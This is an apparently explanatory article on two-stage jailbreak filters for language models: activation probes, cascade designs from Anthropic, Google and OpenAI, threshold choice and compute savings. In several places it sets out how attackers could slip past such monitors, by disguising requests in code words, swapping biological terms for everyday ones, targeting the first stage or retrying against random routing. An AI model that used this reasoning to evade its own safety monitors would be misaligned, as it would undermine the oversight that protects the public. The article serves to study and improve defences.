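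Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore used log-space AUROC, which puts the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale and measures the area under the ROC curve between 0.1% and 10%. The range from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. Suppose a classifier catches 50% of attacks at false positive rates below 1%, 95% between 1% and 10%, and all of them above that. Its ordinary AUROC is 99%, and its log-space AUROC is 72.5%. Random guessing scores 50% on ordinary AUROC and about 2% on log-space AUROC.

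The table shows how the probes ranked against classifiers built from smaller models of the same family. The compute figures are shares of the largest model's compute, and 0.1% and 4.25% are only illustrative.

| Detector | Approximate cost | Log-space AUROC compared with the separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | below the smallest, which costs 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | between those costing 2% and 9% |
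| Suffix probe | 3% | between those costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | about level with the one costing 25% |

The first two probes have identical weights, so the difference between them comes entirely from how they combine the token scores. This is consistent with plain averages working poorly on long prompts.

### Retraining one layer

The method in the last row of the table is a compromise between a probe and a separate classifier. The protected model runs as usual up to its final layer. The original final layer then produces the reply, while a retrained copy classifies the prompt by predicting whether the word after an appended question about biological harm should be "harmful" or "not". Retraining the copy can't damage the model's other abilities because the original layer is unchanged.

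Retraining a single layer came close to the performance of a fully retrained version of the largest model. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement, which suggests that the earlier layers already represent most of what the classifier needs.

These partly retrained models looked much worse on text similar to their training data, where their error was about as high as that of much smaller models. Those smaller models did far worse on the actual test. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think starting from a larger model helps a classifier cope with unfamiliar inputs. If so, a developer who chose between detectors by their error on synthetic data could easily pick the wrong one.

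These results don't show how well the detectors would work against someone trying to evade them, because the red teamers had attacked Claude 3.5 models without knowing about the probes, which ran on Claude 3 Sonnet models. The comparison may also be unfair to small classifiers. A company planning to run one on all its traffic could train it on much more data, or train it to imitate a larger classifier, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues say either might change the result.

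### Learning keywords instead of intent

Anthropic's weighted loss concentrates training on the highest-scoring stretch of an exchange. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) argues that this teaches probes to react to alarming words. In one of its examples, a probe trained with Anthropic's method flagged a novelist's question about whether "Neo-Ebola" sounds too derivative as the name of a fictional disease.

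The paper tests the method on open models, but it is not an independent check because several of its co-authors, including Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei, work at Anthropic. It proposes a different loss, which still averages scores over 16 tokens but then computes a single cross-entropy from the mean of the eight highest averages. For harmless exchanges, the loss adds a penalty to discourage sharp peaks.

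The benefit depended heavily on which harmless text the probe had to distinguish from attacks. He, Sel and colleagues first compared the 7,000 red-team exchanges with ordinary WildChat conversations. Log-space AUROC rose only from 94.2% to 95.2% with Gemma 2 9B as the protected model, and from 86.7% to 94.1% with Qwen3-8B. In a second test, the harmless conversations were also about biology, and AUROC rose from about 47% to 74% with Gemma and from about 35% to 67% with Qwen.

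The low starting scores on the biology test matter more for a filter than the new loss function. They show that a probe can do very well against general chat and still struggle to separate a weapons request from ordinary biology. Anthropic used general chat to set the thresholds in its own comparison.

The improvement is clearer than the reason for it. The new loss is meant to require evidence from several places in the text, but the windows advance one token at a time, so a single extreme token falls inside 16 of them and could produce all eight of the highest averages.

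He and colleagues also found that a slower moving average worked better once the probe was in use. Giving each new score 10% of the weight worked better than giving it 30%, 50% or 70%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had settled on 50%. The exchanges in the newer study averaged about 3,000 tokens, which may partly explain the difference. Developers probably need to tune this setting for each probe.

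### Which activations to read

Cunningham and colleagues' probe worked best when it read every layer. Other results are mixed. *ForeSight* (2026), which tries to forecast harmful replies early, supports combining layers. Its single-layer probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of about 60%, while a method that selected useful activations from several layers reached 73%. However, selecting the activations may have helped as much as adding layers.

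The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) finds almost no benefit from using more layers. The AUROC for harmful replies stayed between 96.5% and 96.8% as the number of layers rose from one to eight, and the final layer alone reached 96.5%. These findings may not conflict, because ordinary AUROC barely reflects performance at very low false positive rates, and Anthropic's thresholds allowed refusals on just 0.1% of WildChat. Extra layers also add little overhead to a linear probe, but they add parameters, memory use and delay to a larger detector.

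Probes can also read different vectors within a layer. Most read the running vector to which every layer adds its results. He et al. instead read a layer's results before they are added, either from its attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, or from its MLP, the small network that processes each token separately. On chemical weapons, reading MLP outputs instead of the running vector raised log-space AUROC by 6.6 to 12 percentage points in all three models. On biological weapons, the gains were smaller, and attention outputs were best for two models and MLP outputs for the third.

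### Adding an instruction before the probe reads

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, studied the idea behind the suffix probe, which they call prompted probing. At OpenAI, they asked a version of GPT-4o whether a passage contained, for example, violence or harassment, and trained a linear probe on the last token of the prompt.

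The instruction helped less as the training set grew. That may explain why the suffix probe in Anthropic's 2025 study, which used 70,000 training prompts, did no better than the moving-average probe. Tillman and Mossing also note, from informal experience, that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly beat their best methods.

A larger training set doesn't help much if real attacks differ from the examples in it. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested prompted probing on attacks from unfamiliar sources. Using 13 public collections of jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless chat, they repeatedly trained a probe with one collection left out and tested it on that collection. The best instructions improved AUROC by up to about four percentage points on average, and the instruction to classify inputs as malicious or benign helped in 22 of 27 combinations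 of model and collection.

To find out which part of the instruction mattered, they compared several versions of similar length. Unrelated text, or a request to read the message carefully, had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Asking the model to classify the input as "A" or "B", without explaining either label, improved AUROC almost as much as asking whether the input was malicious or benign.

The meaningless labels worked less well at a strict threshold. The table shows the average share of malicious inputs the probe caught at a 1% false positive rate, across the nine collections that contain such inputs.

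| Protected model | No instruction | "A" or "B" | "Malicious" or "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 18% | 35% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 34% | 35% |

This table is more useful for judging a filter than the AUROC results, and it shows better detection when the instruction names the real classes. David and Fomin caution that detection at a single threshold is a noisy measure, so the sizes of the gains are less reliable than their direction. Even with the best instruction, the probes missed about half or more of the malicious inputs. The test was harder than Anthropic's in one respect, because every attack came from a collection the probe had not trained on. The models were also much smaller.

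Instructions also helped probes that combine scores from many tokens, including attention probes. Across four such designs, instructions raised AUROC in 110 of 120 combinations of model, layer, design and instruction, usually by a few percentage points or less.

The main instruction is only 29 tokens long. The serving software can process it after the user's message, read the probe's score and then restore the model's earlier state, so the instruction doesn't affect the reply. David and Fomin tested this only on users' inputs. To monitor a reply this way, the software would have to reinsert the instruction at intervals as the reply grew, and each insertion would require more computation.

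## How does a two-stage filter decide what to escalate and what to refuse?

In the simplest two-stage filter, an exchange passes if its first-stage score is below a threshold. Otherwise, it goes to the second stage, which alone decides whether to refuse it. Anthropic's production filter also escalates exchanges this way, but it combines both stages' scores to make the final decision. In Google's design, the probe refuses the highest-scoring inputs by itself and sends only the uncertain ones to the second stage.

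### The simple gate

With a simple gate, the filter refuses an exchange only if both stages flag it. The second stage runs only on exchanges the first stage flags, so it can correct the first stage's false alarms but not its misses.

Suppose the first stage flags 98% of attacks and the second would flag 95% if it ran on all of them. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first stage misses 20 and the second would miss 50. The total number of attacks the filter misses depends on how many both stages would miss.

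| Overlap between the misses | Attacks missed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| The second stage would also miss all 20 | 50 | 95% |
| The second stage would also miss 1 of the 20 | 69 | 93.1% |
| The second stage would catch all 20 | 70 | 93% |

The middle row is what we would expect if the errors were independent, since the second stage would also miss 5% of the 20 attacks the first stage misses. In general, if the stages catch shares a and b of attacks, the filter catches at least a + b − 1 and at most the smaller of a and b. With independent errors, it catches a × b.

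In practice, the two stages' errors are probably not independent, because a well-disguised attack is likely to be hard for both. That moves the total towards 95%. An attacker who looks for inputs that the first stage scores as harmless moves the total the other way, and could also lower the first stage's 98%. Lowering the second threshold doesn't catch these inputs, because the second stage can refuse only what the first stage escalates.

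The same algebra applies to false alarms. Adding a first stage cannot increase the number of harmless exchanges the filter refuses, because both stages must flag an exchange before the filter refuses it. If the first stage flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second would flag 0.1%, the filter refuses at most 0.1% of them, and only 0.005% if the errors are independent.

### How a weaker first stage can improve the result

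A gate reduces compute by keeping some inputs from the second stage, so it can only remove refusals. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a two-stage classifier still often did slightly better than its second stage alone, even though the second stage was their strongest model. They think this happened because the two stages made different mistakes. With a low enough first threshold, the gate removed many of the second stage's false alarms and few of its correct detections.

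The operator can then use the reduction in false alarms to catch more attacks. The table shows how this works with invented numbers.

| Filter | Attacks refused, out of 1,000 | Harmless exchanges refused, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Second stage alone | 950 | 100 |
| Gate added, same second threshold | 945 | 60 |
| Second stage alone, lower threshold | 965 | 165 |
| Gate added, lower second threshold | 960 | 100 |

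The first and last filters refuse the same number of harmless exchanges, but the last one stops ten more attacks.

This advantage disappears if the first stage's threshold is too high. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that the two-stage classifier could then do worse than the first stage alone. The first stage allows everything that scores below its threshold without a second check, whereas a first stage used alone could have a lower threshold and catch some of those attacks. The researchers also warn that the improvement on a fixed set of attacks may not carry over to attackers who target the first stage.

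### Anthropic's weighted average

In Anthropic's production filter, a probe score above the first threshold triggers the external classifier, as with a simple gate. Cunningham and colleagues then compute a final score from both logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

The filter refuses the exchange if the final logit is high enough. The following examples use invented thresholds of −2 for escalation and 0 for refusal.

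Suppose a user asks for a dangerous recipe in code words. The probe gives the exchange a logit of 3, but the code words mislead the external classifier, which gives it −2. The final logit is 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × (−2) = 0.75, so the filter refuses. A simple gate would have used only the classifier's logit for the final decision and let the recipe through.

Suppose a novelist asks about a fictional epidemic. The probe gives the question a logit of −1, which indicates that it is probably harmless but is still high enough to escalate. The classifier gives it 1. The final logit is −0.55 + 0.45 = −0.10, so the novelist gets an answer, whereas a simple gate would have refused the question.

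With averaging, a confident mistake by the probe can cause a refusal even if the classifier would have cleared the exchange. The filter therefore loses the simple gate's guarantee that it will refuse no more harmless exchanges than its second stage would alone.

The classifier cannot catch an attack that the probe fails to escalate. If the probe scored an attack at −3 and the classifier would have scored it at 5, the final logit would be 0.60, enough for a refusal. But −3 is below the escalation threshold, so the classifier never runs.

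A stage's influence depends on the range of its logits as well as its weight. If the classifier's logits typically ranged from −10 to 10 and the probe's from −3 to 3, the classifier would usually determine the outcome despite its smaller weight.

### Why different errors make averaging work

Suppose two classifiers are equally accurate and each score is the correct value plus a random error. If the errors have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the error of the average has variance

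σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging halves the variance if ρ is 0 but changes nothing if ρ is 1, because the classifiers then always make the same error. The table shows the effect on attacks whose correct score is two standard deviations above the refusal threshold, assuming the errors are normally distributed and the threshold stays the same.

| Correlation between errors | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
| One classifier alone | 2.3% |
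| 0.9 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

Independent errors therefore reduce detection under a simple gate, which misses any jailbreak that either stage misses. Averaging the scores can instead improve detection, because a high score from one stage can make up for a low score from the other, provided that the exchange reaches the second stage.

Cunningham and colleagues tested how similar their detectors' mistakes were on the red-team exchanges from the previous section. They used Spearman rank correlation, which compares how two detectors rank the same exchanges and equals 1 if the rankings are identical. The Haiku classifier's ranking correlated less with the probe's than with the smaller external classifier's.

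The difference probably arises because both external classifiers read text, while the probe reads the protected model's activations. The training data can't explain the difference, because all three detectors learned from the same distribution of examples.

A low correlation between two detectors' scores isn't enough to show that averaging them will help, since random scores would also have a low correlation with either detector's. The attack success rates are better evidence. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's let through far fewer attacks than using either alone. Averaging the two external classifiers' scores gave only a modest improvement, although that pair takes more compute to run.

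The team chose the weights for each pair to minimise the attack success rate on the test set, so the averages look somewhat better than they would on new attacks. The effect is probably small for the probe paired with the Haiku classifier, because the team tuned only one number and equal weights worked almost as well.

A bigger concern is that most of these attacks probably targeted external classifiers, not probes. The correlation could be higher for attacks designed to fool both.

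### Google's two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe's score:

- at or below the lower threshold, the input passes
- at or above the upper threshold, the filter blocks it without running the second stage
- between the thresholds, the second stage decides

Their second stage is a Gemini model prompted to classify the input. It returns yes or no, so there is no score to average with the probe's logit.

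Letting the probe block high-scoring requests outright can catch attacks that the second stage would miss. Suppose the probe blocks 60% of attacks, passes 2% and sends 38% to the second stage, which catches 90% of those it receives. The filter catches 60% + 34.2% = 94.2% of attacks. But the second stage then can't correct false alarms that score above the upper threshold, and it still can't catch attacks that score below the lower one.

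The upper threshold saves little compute in ordinary traffic, because very few exchanges score above it. It mainly affects accuracy, and whether it helps depends on which stage is more reliable on the exchanges the probe scores highest.

The table compares the three rules on four exchanges, using the thresholds from the earlier examples and an upper threshold of 4 for Google's rule. A positive classifier logit counts as a yes.

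| Probe logit | Classifier logit | Simple gate | Weighted average | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5 | pass | pass | pass |
| −1 | 1 | refuse | pass | refuse |
| 3 | −2 | pass | refuse | pass |
| 5 | −7 | pass | pass | refuse |

All three rules pass the first exchange because the classifier never runs. The classifier scores the last exchange as so clearly harmless that its score outweighs the probe's in the average, but Google's rule refuses the exchange without using the classifier.

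In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggested averaging and a three-way rule as possible improvements on the simple gate. Neither Anthropic's later paper nor Google's compares all three on the same exchanges, so the choice between them rests mostly on reasoning like this.

A developer could also train a separate model to decide what to defer, using features of the input instead of just the probe's score. Kramár and colleagues note that this might give better results but would complicate training. Their own method works with any already trained probe.

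### Choosing the thresholds

Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade was a simple gate. They used known attacks to set the first stage's threshold and harmless traffic to set the second's. They chose the second threshold so that the second stage, running alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. With these settings, about 10% of traffic went to the second stage. In the later production system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic.

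With a simple gate, the developer can safely set the second stage's threshold separately. If the second stage would refuse 0.1% of a set of conversations on its own, the whole filter can't refuse more than 0.1% of them, because only escalated conversations reach the second stage. With a weighted average of the two stages' scores, the developer has to choose the refusal threshold using the combined score.

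Kramár and colleagues instead reduce the trade-off to one number. They calculate an error rate for each collection of validation prompts, multiply each rate by a weight, and divide the total by the sum of the weights. They then choose the threshold that gives the lowest result. The weights are:

- 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic
- 5 for missed attacks
- 2 for false alarms on "hard negatives", harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks

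Suppose there were only one set of ordinary prompts and one of attacks. A threshold with a false positive rate of 0.5% and a false negative rate of 10% would score (50 × 0.5 + 5 × 10) / 55 = 1.36%. A lower threshold with rates of 1% and 6% would score (50 × 1 + 5 × 6) / 55 = 1.45%. The method would choose the first threshold, which has the lower score, even though it misses four more attacks in every hundred.

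These weights apply to rates, so the relative weight of each individual mistake depends on how common attacks are. If one exchange in 10,000 were an attack, a million exchanges would include 100 attacks. One percentage point of false alarms would then be about 10,000 wrongful refusals, and ten percentage points of missed attacks would be ten attacks. Under these weights, the two are equally bad, so one missed attack would count as much as 1,000 wrongful refusals.

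Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the filters missed too many. For their main design, the attention probe with rolling windows, this cut the share of short attacks missed from 16.7% to 8.6% but raised the false alarm rate on ordinary short prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%.

### Finding the best pair of thresholds

A cascade with two thresholds has many possible settings, which differ in compute use and error rate. A simple way to explore them is to defer every input whose score falls within a chosen distance of the probe's usual threshold. Kramár and colleagues found that moving the two thresholds independently works better.

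The method sorts the validation prompts by probe score and starts with a filter that sends all of them to the external classifier. It then assigns prompts to the probe instead, starting with those that add the fewest errors per classifier call saved. Of these prompts, the probe passes those from the low-scoring end and refuses those from the high-scoring end.

The table lists ten invented prompts in order of probe score, lowest first. The penalty is 2 points for a wrongful refusal and 1 point for a missed attack. The last two columns show how the total changes if the probe handles the prompt instead of the classifier.

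| Prompt | Type | Classifier's decision | Change if the probe passes it | Change if the probe refuses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmless | pass | 0 | +2 |
| 2 | harmless | refuse (wrong) | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | harmless | pass | 0 | +2 |
| 4 | attack | refuse | +1 | 0 |
| 5 | harmless | pass | 0 | +2 |
| 6 | harmless | pass | 0 | +2 |
| 7 | attack | pass (wrong) | 0 | −1 |
| 8 | harmless | pass | 0 | +2 |
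| 9 | attack | refuse | +1 | 0 |
| 10 | attack | pass (wrong) | 0 | −1 |

The classifier alone makes three mistakes, which add up to 4 points. Refusing prompt 10 with the probe saves one call and removes 1 point. Passing prompt 2 would remove 2 points, but the method uses thresholds, so it can only take prompts in order from either end and must pass prompt 1 as well. Passing both saves two calls and removes 2 points, which is 1 point per call, the same as refusing prompt 10.

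Next, the probe can pass prompt 3 and refuse prompt 9 with no change in errors. After that, every option adds errors. Refusing prompts 7 and 8 would add 1 point and save two calls, or 0.5 points per call. Passing prompts 4 to 8 would also add 1 point but save five calls, or 0.2 points per call, so the method passes them.

| What the probe handles | Classifier calls | Error cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 4 |
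| Refuses 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Also passes 1 and 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Also passes 3 and refuses 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Also passes 4 to 8 | 0 | 2 |

The best filter defers prompts 4 to 8 to the classifier. Its penalty is 1 point, compared with 2 for the probe alone and 4 for the classifier alone, because the probe correctly classifies the prompts at both ends of the list that the classifier would get wrong.

A band symmetric around the probe's own best threshold would not have produced this setting. That threshold is between prompts 8 and 9. If the scores were evenly spaced, a symmetric band wide enough to include prompt 4 would also include prompts 9 and 10. The filter would then make seven calls and lose 2 points, no better than the probe alone.

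Sorting the prompts takes most of the time, so the procedure is fast even for large validation sets. Its results are only as reliable as the data. On Google's test data, deferring a small share of prompts also gave a lower error than the probe or the language model alone, but the error bars were wide and overlapped. Kramár and colleagues drew the curve by trying thresholds on the test data, so the lowest error on it is probably slightly optimistic. They give the share deferred at that point as 8% in most of the paper but about 3% in an appendix.

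### Random routing

No pair of thresholds in the example gives a useful compromise between five calls and none. Passing just prompt 4 would still leave four calls, and the errors would total 2 points, the same as using the probe alone. An operator limited to 2.5 calls on average could switch at random between the last two filters in the table, using each half the time, and the errors would then average 1.5 points.

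Random routing works in theory but is unwise for a jailbreak filter, because an attacker can retry. The classifier refuses prompt 4, while the probe alone passes it, so an attacker who submitted it once would have a 50% chance of success. Over five attempts, the chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The average error cost doesn't include this risk because it counts each prompt once.

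Kramár and colleagues caution against random routing for this reason, and cite work by John Hughes and colleagues on attackers who keep resubmitting a request until one version succeeds. They also show that a fixed pair of thresholds always achieves the lowest error. Randomness is useful only for meeting an exact compute budget, and an operator can avoid it by choosing the nearest fixed setting. With fixed thresholds, resubmitting the same text won't change the routing, though an attacker can still reword the request.

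### Detecting a topic or detecting harm

The first stage can select content by topic, without estimating harm. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes a fast classifier that determines only whether content is related to biology. If it is, a reasoning model then determines which category of biological threat the content belongs to, if any, and whether the user can safely see it. The system checks users' messages, calls to external tools and the model's final output.

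The table gives OpenAI's test results. Recall is the share of relevant content that a classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged content that is relevant.

| Stage | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | separate biology from other conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | separate dangerous content from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the two recall figures would not give the share of attacks that the whole system catches. OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline scientific questions and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The topic classifier's recall covers all biology conversations, most of which are presumably harmless, so its recall on attacks alone may be higher or lower.

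A topic is easier to define than harm, and the definition doesn't change when the developer revises its policy on what is dangerous. A topic gate also leaves the difficult judgement to the stronger model. If an attacker surrounds a question about a pathogen with reassuring claims about vaccine research, the conversation is still about biology, so it goes to the second stage. An attacker is more likely to avoid the second stage by replacing every biological term with a kitchen term.

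A topic gate has to escalate every conversation on the topic, including harmless ones such as a student's homework. If 3% of traffic were about biology, a classifier with the recall and precision in the table would escalate about 3.9% of traffic. Raising the threshold would lower that figure, but the classifier would miss more biology conversations. The problem would be worse for cyberattacks, because dangerous requests resemble ordinary programming questions, which make up a large share of chatbot traffic.

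A harm detector like Anthropic's probe can in principle let the homework through and escalate only suspicious requests. In practice, some harm detectors may behave partly like topic detectors. Results from He et al. on biology conversations suggest that some probes trained to detect harm rely heavily on alarming vocabulary.

What the probe is trained to detect also limits how the filter can use its score. If the probe detects harm, the filter can average its score with the second stage's. A high topic score doesn't indicate whether a biology question is dangerous, so averaging it with a harm score, or refusing on the topic score alone, would penalise users for the subject they ask about. A topic classifier therefore works best when it only decides which questions go to the second stage.

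OpenAI may have changed this design since 2025. Its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking lists a ["conversation monitor"] among the safeguards against cyberattacks, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes layered protections, including refusal training and system-level monitors. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests and the monitors examine more context.

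OpenAI also trains Astra's refusals on biological requests separately from its classifiers, so that the model and the filter around it are less likely to fail on the same attacks. Anthropic's averaging similarly relies on its probe and external classifier making different mistakes.

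## How much compute does a two-stage filter save?

A two-stage filter runs its first stage on everything and its second stage only on what the first stage escalates. The average cost per exchange is therefore

cost = first-stage cost + escalation rate × second-stage cost

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used this formula in Anthropic's 2025 study, but replaced the overall escalation rate with the rate for harmless inputs. The two rates are almost equal because harmful inputs are so rare. If one exchange in 1,000 were harmful and the first stage escalated all of those plus 5% of the harmless ones, the overall rate would be 5.1%.

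The table applies the formula to two kinds of first stage. A cost of 1 means running the second stage on all traffic.

| Escalation rate | First stage costs a third as much as the second | First stage is nearly free |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.343 | 0.010 |
| 5.5% | 0.388 | 0.055 |
| 10% | 0.433 | 0.100 |
| 20% | 0.533 | 0.200 |
| 50% | 0.833 | 0.500 |
| 100% | 1.333 | 1.000 |

If the first stage is a small language model, the cascade uses at least a third of the compute needed to run the second stage on every exchange, however few exchanges it escalates. If it escalates more than two thirds of them, it uses more compute than running the second stage on all of them. If the first stage is a probe, the total compute depends almost entirely on the escalation rate.

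### Anthropic's four systems

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second would on the same traffic, and it escalated about 10% of that traffic. The formula gives 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433. The first stage accounts for 77% of this total, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Reducing the second stage's compute or escalating less traffic could therefore have saved at most 23% of the total.

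Replacing the small language model with a probe removed most of the remaining compute. At the same escalation rate, compute would have fallen from 0.433 to 0.1, a factor of 4.3. The production system also escalates less traffic, about 5.5%, which lowers compute to 0.055. Together, the two changes reduce compute by a factor of 7.9, and Cunningham and colleagues report roughly 8.

They compare four systems by relative compute, with the older pair of separate input and output classifiers set at 100.

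| System | Model it protected | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | Claude Opus 4 | 150 |
| First cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 |
| Production cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 |

These numbers are easy to misread because the paper labels them as percentages of "overhead". The production filter uses 3.5% as much compute as the older filter, not 3.5% as much as Claude.

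### How much of the saving comes from cascading

The production system uses about 43 times less compute than the exchange classifier (150 / 3.5), but only part of that saving comes from cascading. The exchange classifier was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, while both cascades use Claude Haiku 4.5 as their second stage. Anthropic also made its serving software more efficient between the exchange classifier and the production system.

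Cunningham and colleagues report that the first cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4, and that the updated second-stage classifier alone would have cut it by a factor of 3. Cascading therefore accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8 (5.4 / 3), somewhat less than the 2.3 (1 / 0.433) predicted by the formula.

The relative compute figures fit the formula better than the factor of 3 does. Running the new second stage on all traffic would take a relative compute of 64, whether calculated as 27.8 / 0.433 or as 3.5 / 0.055. That is 2.3 times less than a classifier with a relative compute of 150. The newer classifier and the engineering therefore probably reduce compute by a factor of 2.3 to 3, and the probe cascade by a factor of 14 to 18.

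For a developer who already has an efficient external classifier, adding a probe with the same escalation rate should reduce compute by a factor of about 18, not 40.

### The claims of 40x, 100x and 1%

Anthropic has published several figures for the savings, and each has a different baseline.

| Claim | What the filter is compared with |
|---|---|
| 5.4 times cheaper (first cascade) | the Haiku 3.5 exchange classifier on all traffic |
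| 8 times cheaper (production) | the first cascade |
| 40 times cheaper (production) | the Haiku 3.5 exchange classifier on all traffic |
| 100 times cheaper (experiment) | the Haiku 4.5 exchange classifier on all traffic |
| about 1% extra compute (production) | the compute used by Claude Opus 4 |

Cunningham and colleagues measured the hundredfold reduction in compute on fixed data, the same red-team exchanges they used to measure the probe's accuracy. They varied the probe's escalation threshold and found that the cascade could miss fewer attacks than the Haiku 4.5 classifier alone while using a hundredth of the compute. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the cascade must have escalated only about 1% of traffic.

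The production filter escalates over five times as much, so it cuts compute only about 18-fold against the same baseline. Cunningham and colleagues don't explain the difference, but escalating more seems sensible because a threshold that just catches the attacks in a fixed collection may miss new ones. Real traffic also probably includes more borderline science than WildChat, the chatbot logs they used to set refusal rates in the experiment.

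Only the 1% figure compares the filter's compute with the protected model's. Anthropic gives this figure for a filter "applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic", although the filter it describes protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the filter escalates 5.5% of traffic, a 1% overhead implies that running the second stage on all traffic would take about 18% as much compute as Opus 4. For a model a fifth the size of Opus 4, the same filter's overhead would be about 5%. Sonnet models are smaller and cheaper than Opus models of the same generation, so the overhead on Sonnet 4.5 is probably above 1%.

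Anthropic's announcement compares the 1% overhead with the 23.7% overhead of the first Constitutional Classifiers. The drop is real, but its size is uncertain because Anthropic measured the 23.7% before Opus 4 existed. Multiplying 23.7% by 3.5% gives 0.8%, but this doesn't confirm the 1% because the 23.7% and the 3.5% refer to different versions of the two-classifier system.

### The 2025 study

A year earlier, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had tested first stages that needed less compute. Their classifiers judged only prompts, partly because input tokens make up the vast majority of the tokens a chat service processes. The second stage was a fully retrained copy of the largest model, which used as much compute as the protected model. They varied the share of prompts that each first stage escalated, and plotted log-space AUROC, which measures detection at low false positive rates, against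 total compute.

The moving-average probe and the single retrained layer were the best first stages. With either one, the filter used less than a tenth as much compute as the second stage alone, without a significant loss in performance. When the filter's total compute had to stay below 5% of the largest model's, the moving-average probe was best.

The formula shows that the probe performs best at the lowest budgets because any compute the first stage uses is unavailable for the second. The next table uses the study's illustrative compute figures to show what share of prompts each first stage could escalate within two budgets, each expressed as a share of the protected model's compute.

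| First stage | Its cost | Can escalate with a 10% budget | Can escalate with a 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | 9.9% | 4.9% |
| Small separate classifier | 2% | 8% | 3% |
| Probe on an appended question | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | 5.75% | 0.75% |
| Medium separate classifier | 9% | 1% | none |

The retrained layer is more accurate than the probe, but with a 5% budget it could send only one prompt in 133 to the second stage. With a 10% budget, it can send enough prompts for its accuracy to matter.

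A tenfold saving is less impressive here because the original filter doubled the compute for each prompt, so the two-stage version could still add up to 10%. But the same thresholds would probably escalate a smaller share of ordinary traffic, which has fewer harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

### A smaller saving on high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues, who work outside the large AI companies, found a smaller saving in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They tested probes on detecting high-stakes conversations, a broader task than jailbreak detection. A conversation is high-stakes if what the model says or does could have serious real-world consequences, as with medical or investment advice. Most such conversations are legitimate, so the monitor is meant to pick out the ones that need closer attention.

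The researchers trained probes on layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, using about 8,000 short texts written by GPT-4o. They tested the probes on about 6,500 conversations from six other collections, including medical notes, messages about mental health and requests from red teamers. GPT-4o labelled these too, and they kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples. For comparison, they prompted or fine-tuned language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

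The best probe performed about as well as the medium-sized language models, using roughly a millionth of the compute. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone if false alarms directly affected users. They suggest using the probe as an initial filter at a false positive rate of 20% to 40%, where it catches many more high-stakes conversations. The second stage would then also have to check 20% to 40% of the other conversations, which limits the compute saving to a factor of between 2.5 and 5.

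Their cascade chose which conversations to escalate differently from Anthropic's. It ranked all conversations by probe score, sent those closest to the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores. The rest kept their probe scores. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scoring only the middle 40%, the cascade performed as well as that model did alone on all the conversations, using 2.5 times less compute. Across the stronger language models, equal performance typically took two to three times less compute.

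The cascade never beat Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest language model tested, but it came close with much less compute. Adding a weak second stage, a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, gave better results than either the probe or Gemma alone when Gemma was fine-tuned, but much worse results than the probe alone when Gemma was only prompted.

The saving is smaller than Anthropic's mainly because the cascade escalated so many conversations. It chose those near the median probe score, which works when half of the conversations are high-stakes because the two groups overlap roughly there. If only one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, the median conversation would be obviously harmless, and the cascade would use its compute on the wrong cases. McKenzie and colleagues advise against using this rule in a deployed system.

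### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues studied requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini products, but the compute figures come from test prompts, not live traffic.

The probes were trained on 3,175 prompts, and every classifier was tested on nine collections. The table shows how each collection was used and the reported weight of each error rate.

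| Collection | Used for | Stated weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | training, thresholds, test | 50 |
| Ordinary coding questions with very long code attached | test | 50 |
| Short, harmless security questions that resemble attacks | training, test | 2 |
| Conversations about security that stay harmless | training, test | 2 |
| Short attacks | training, thresholds, test | 5 |
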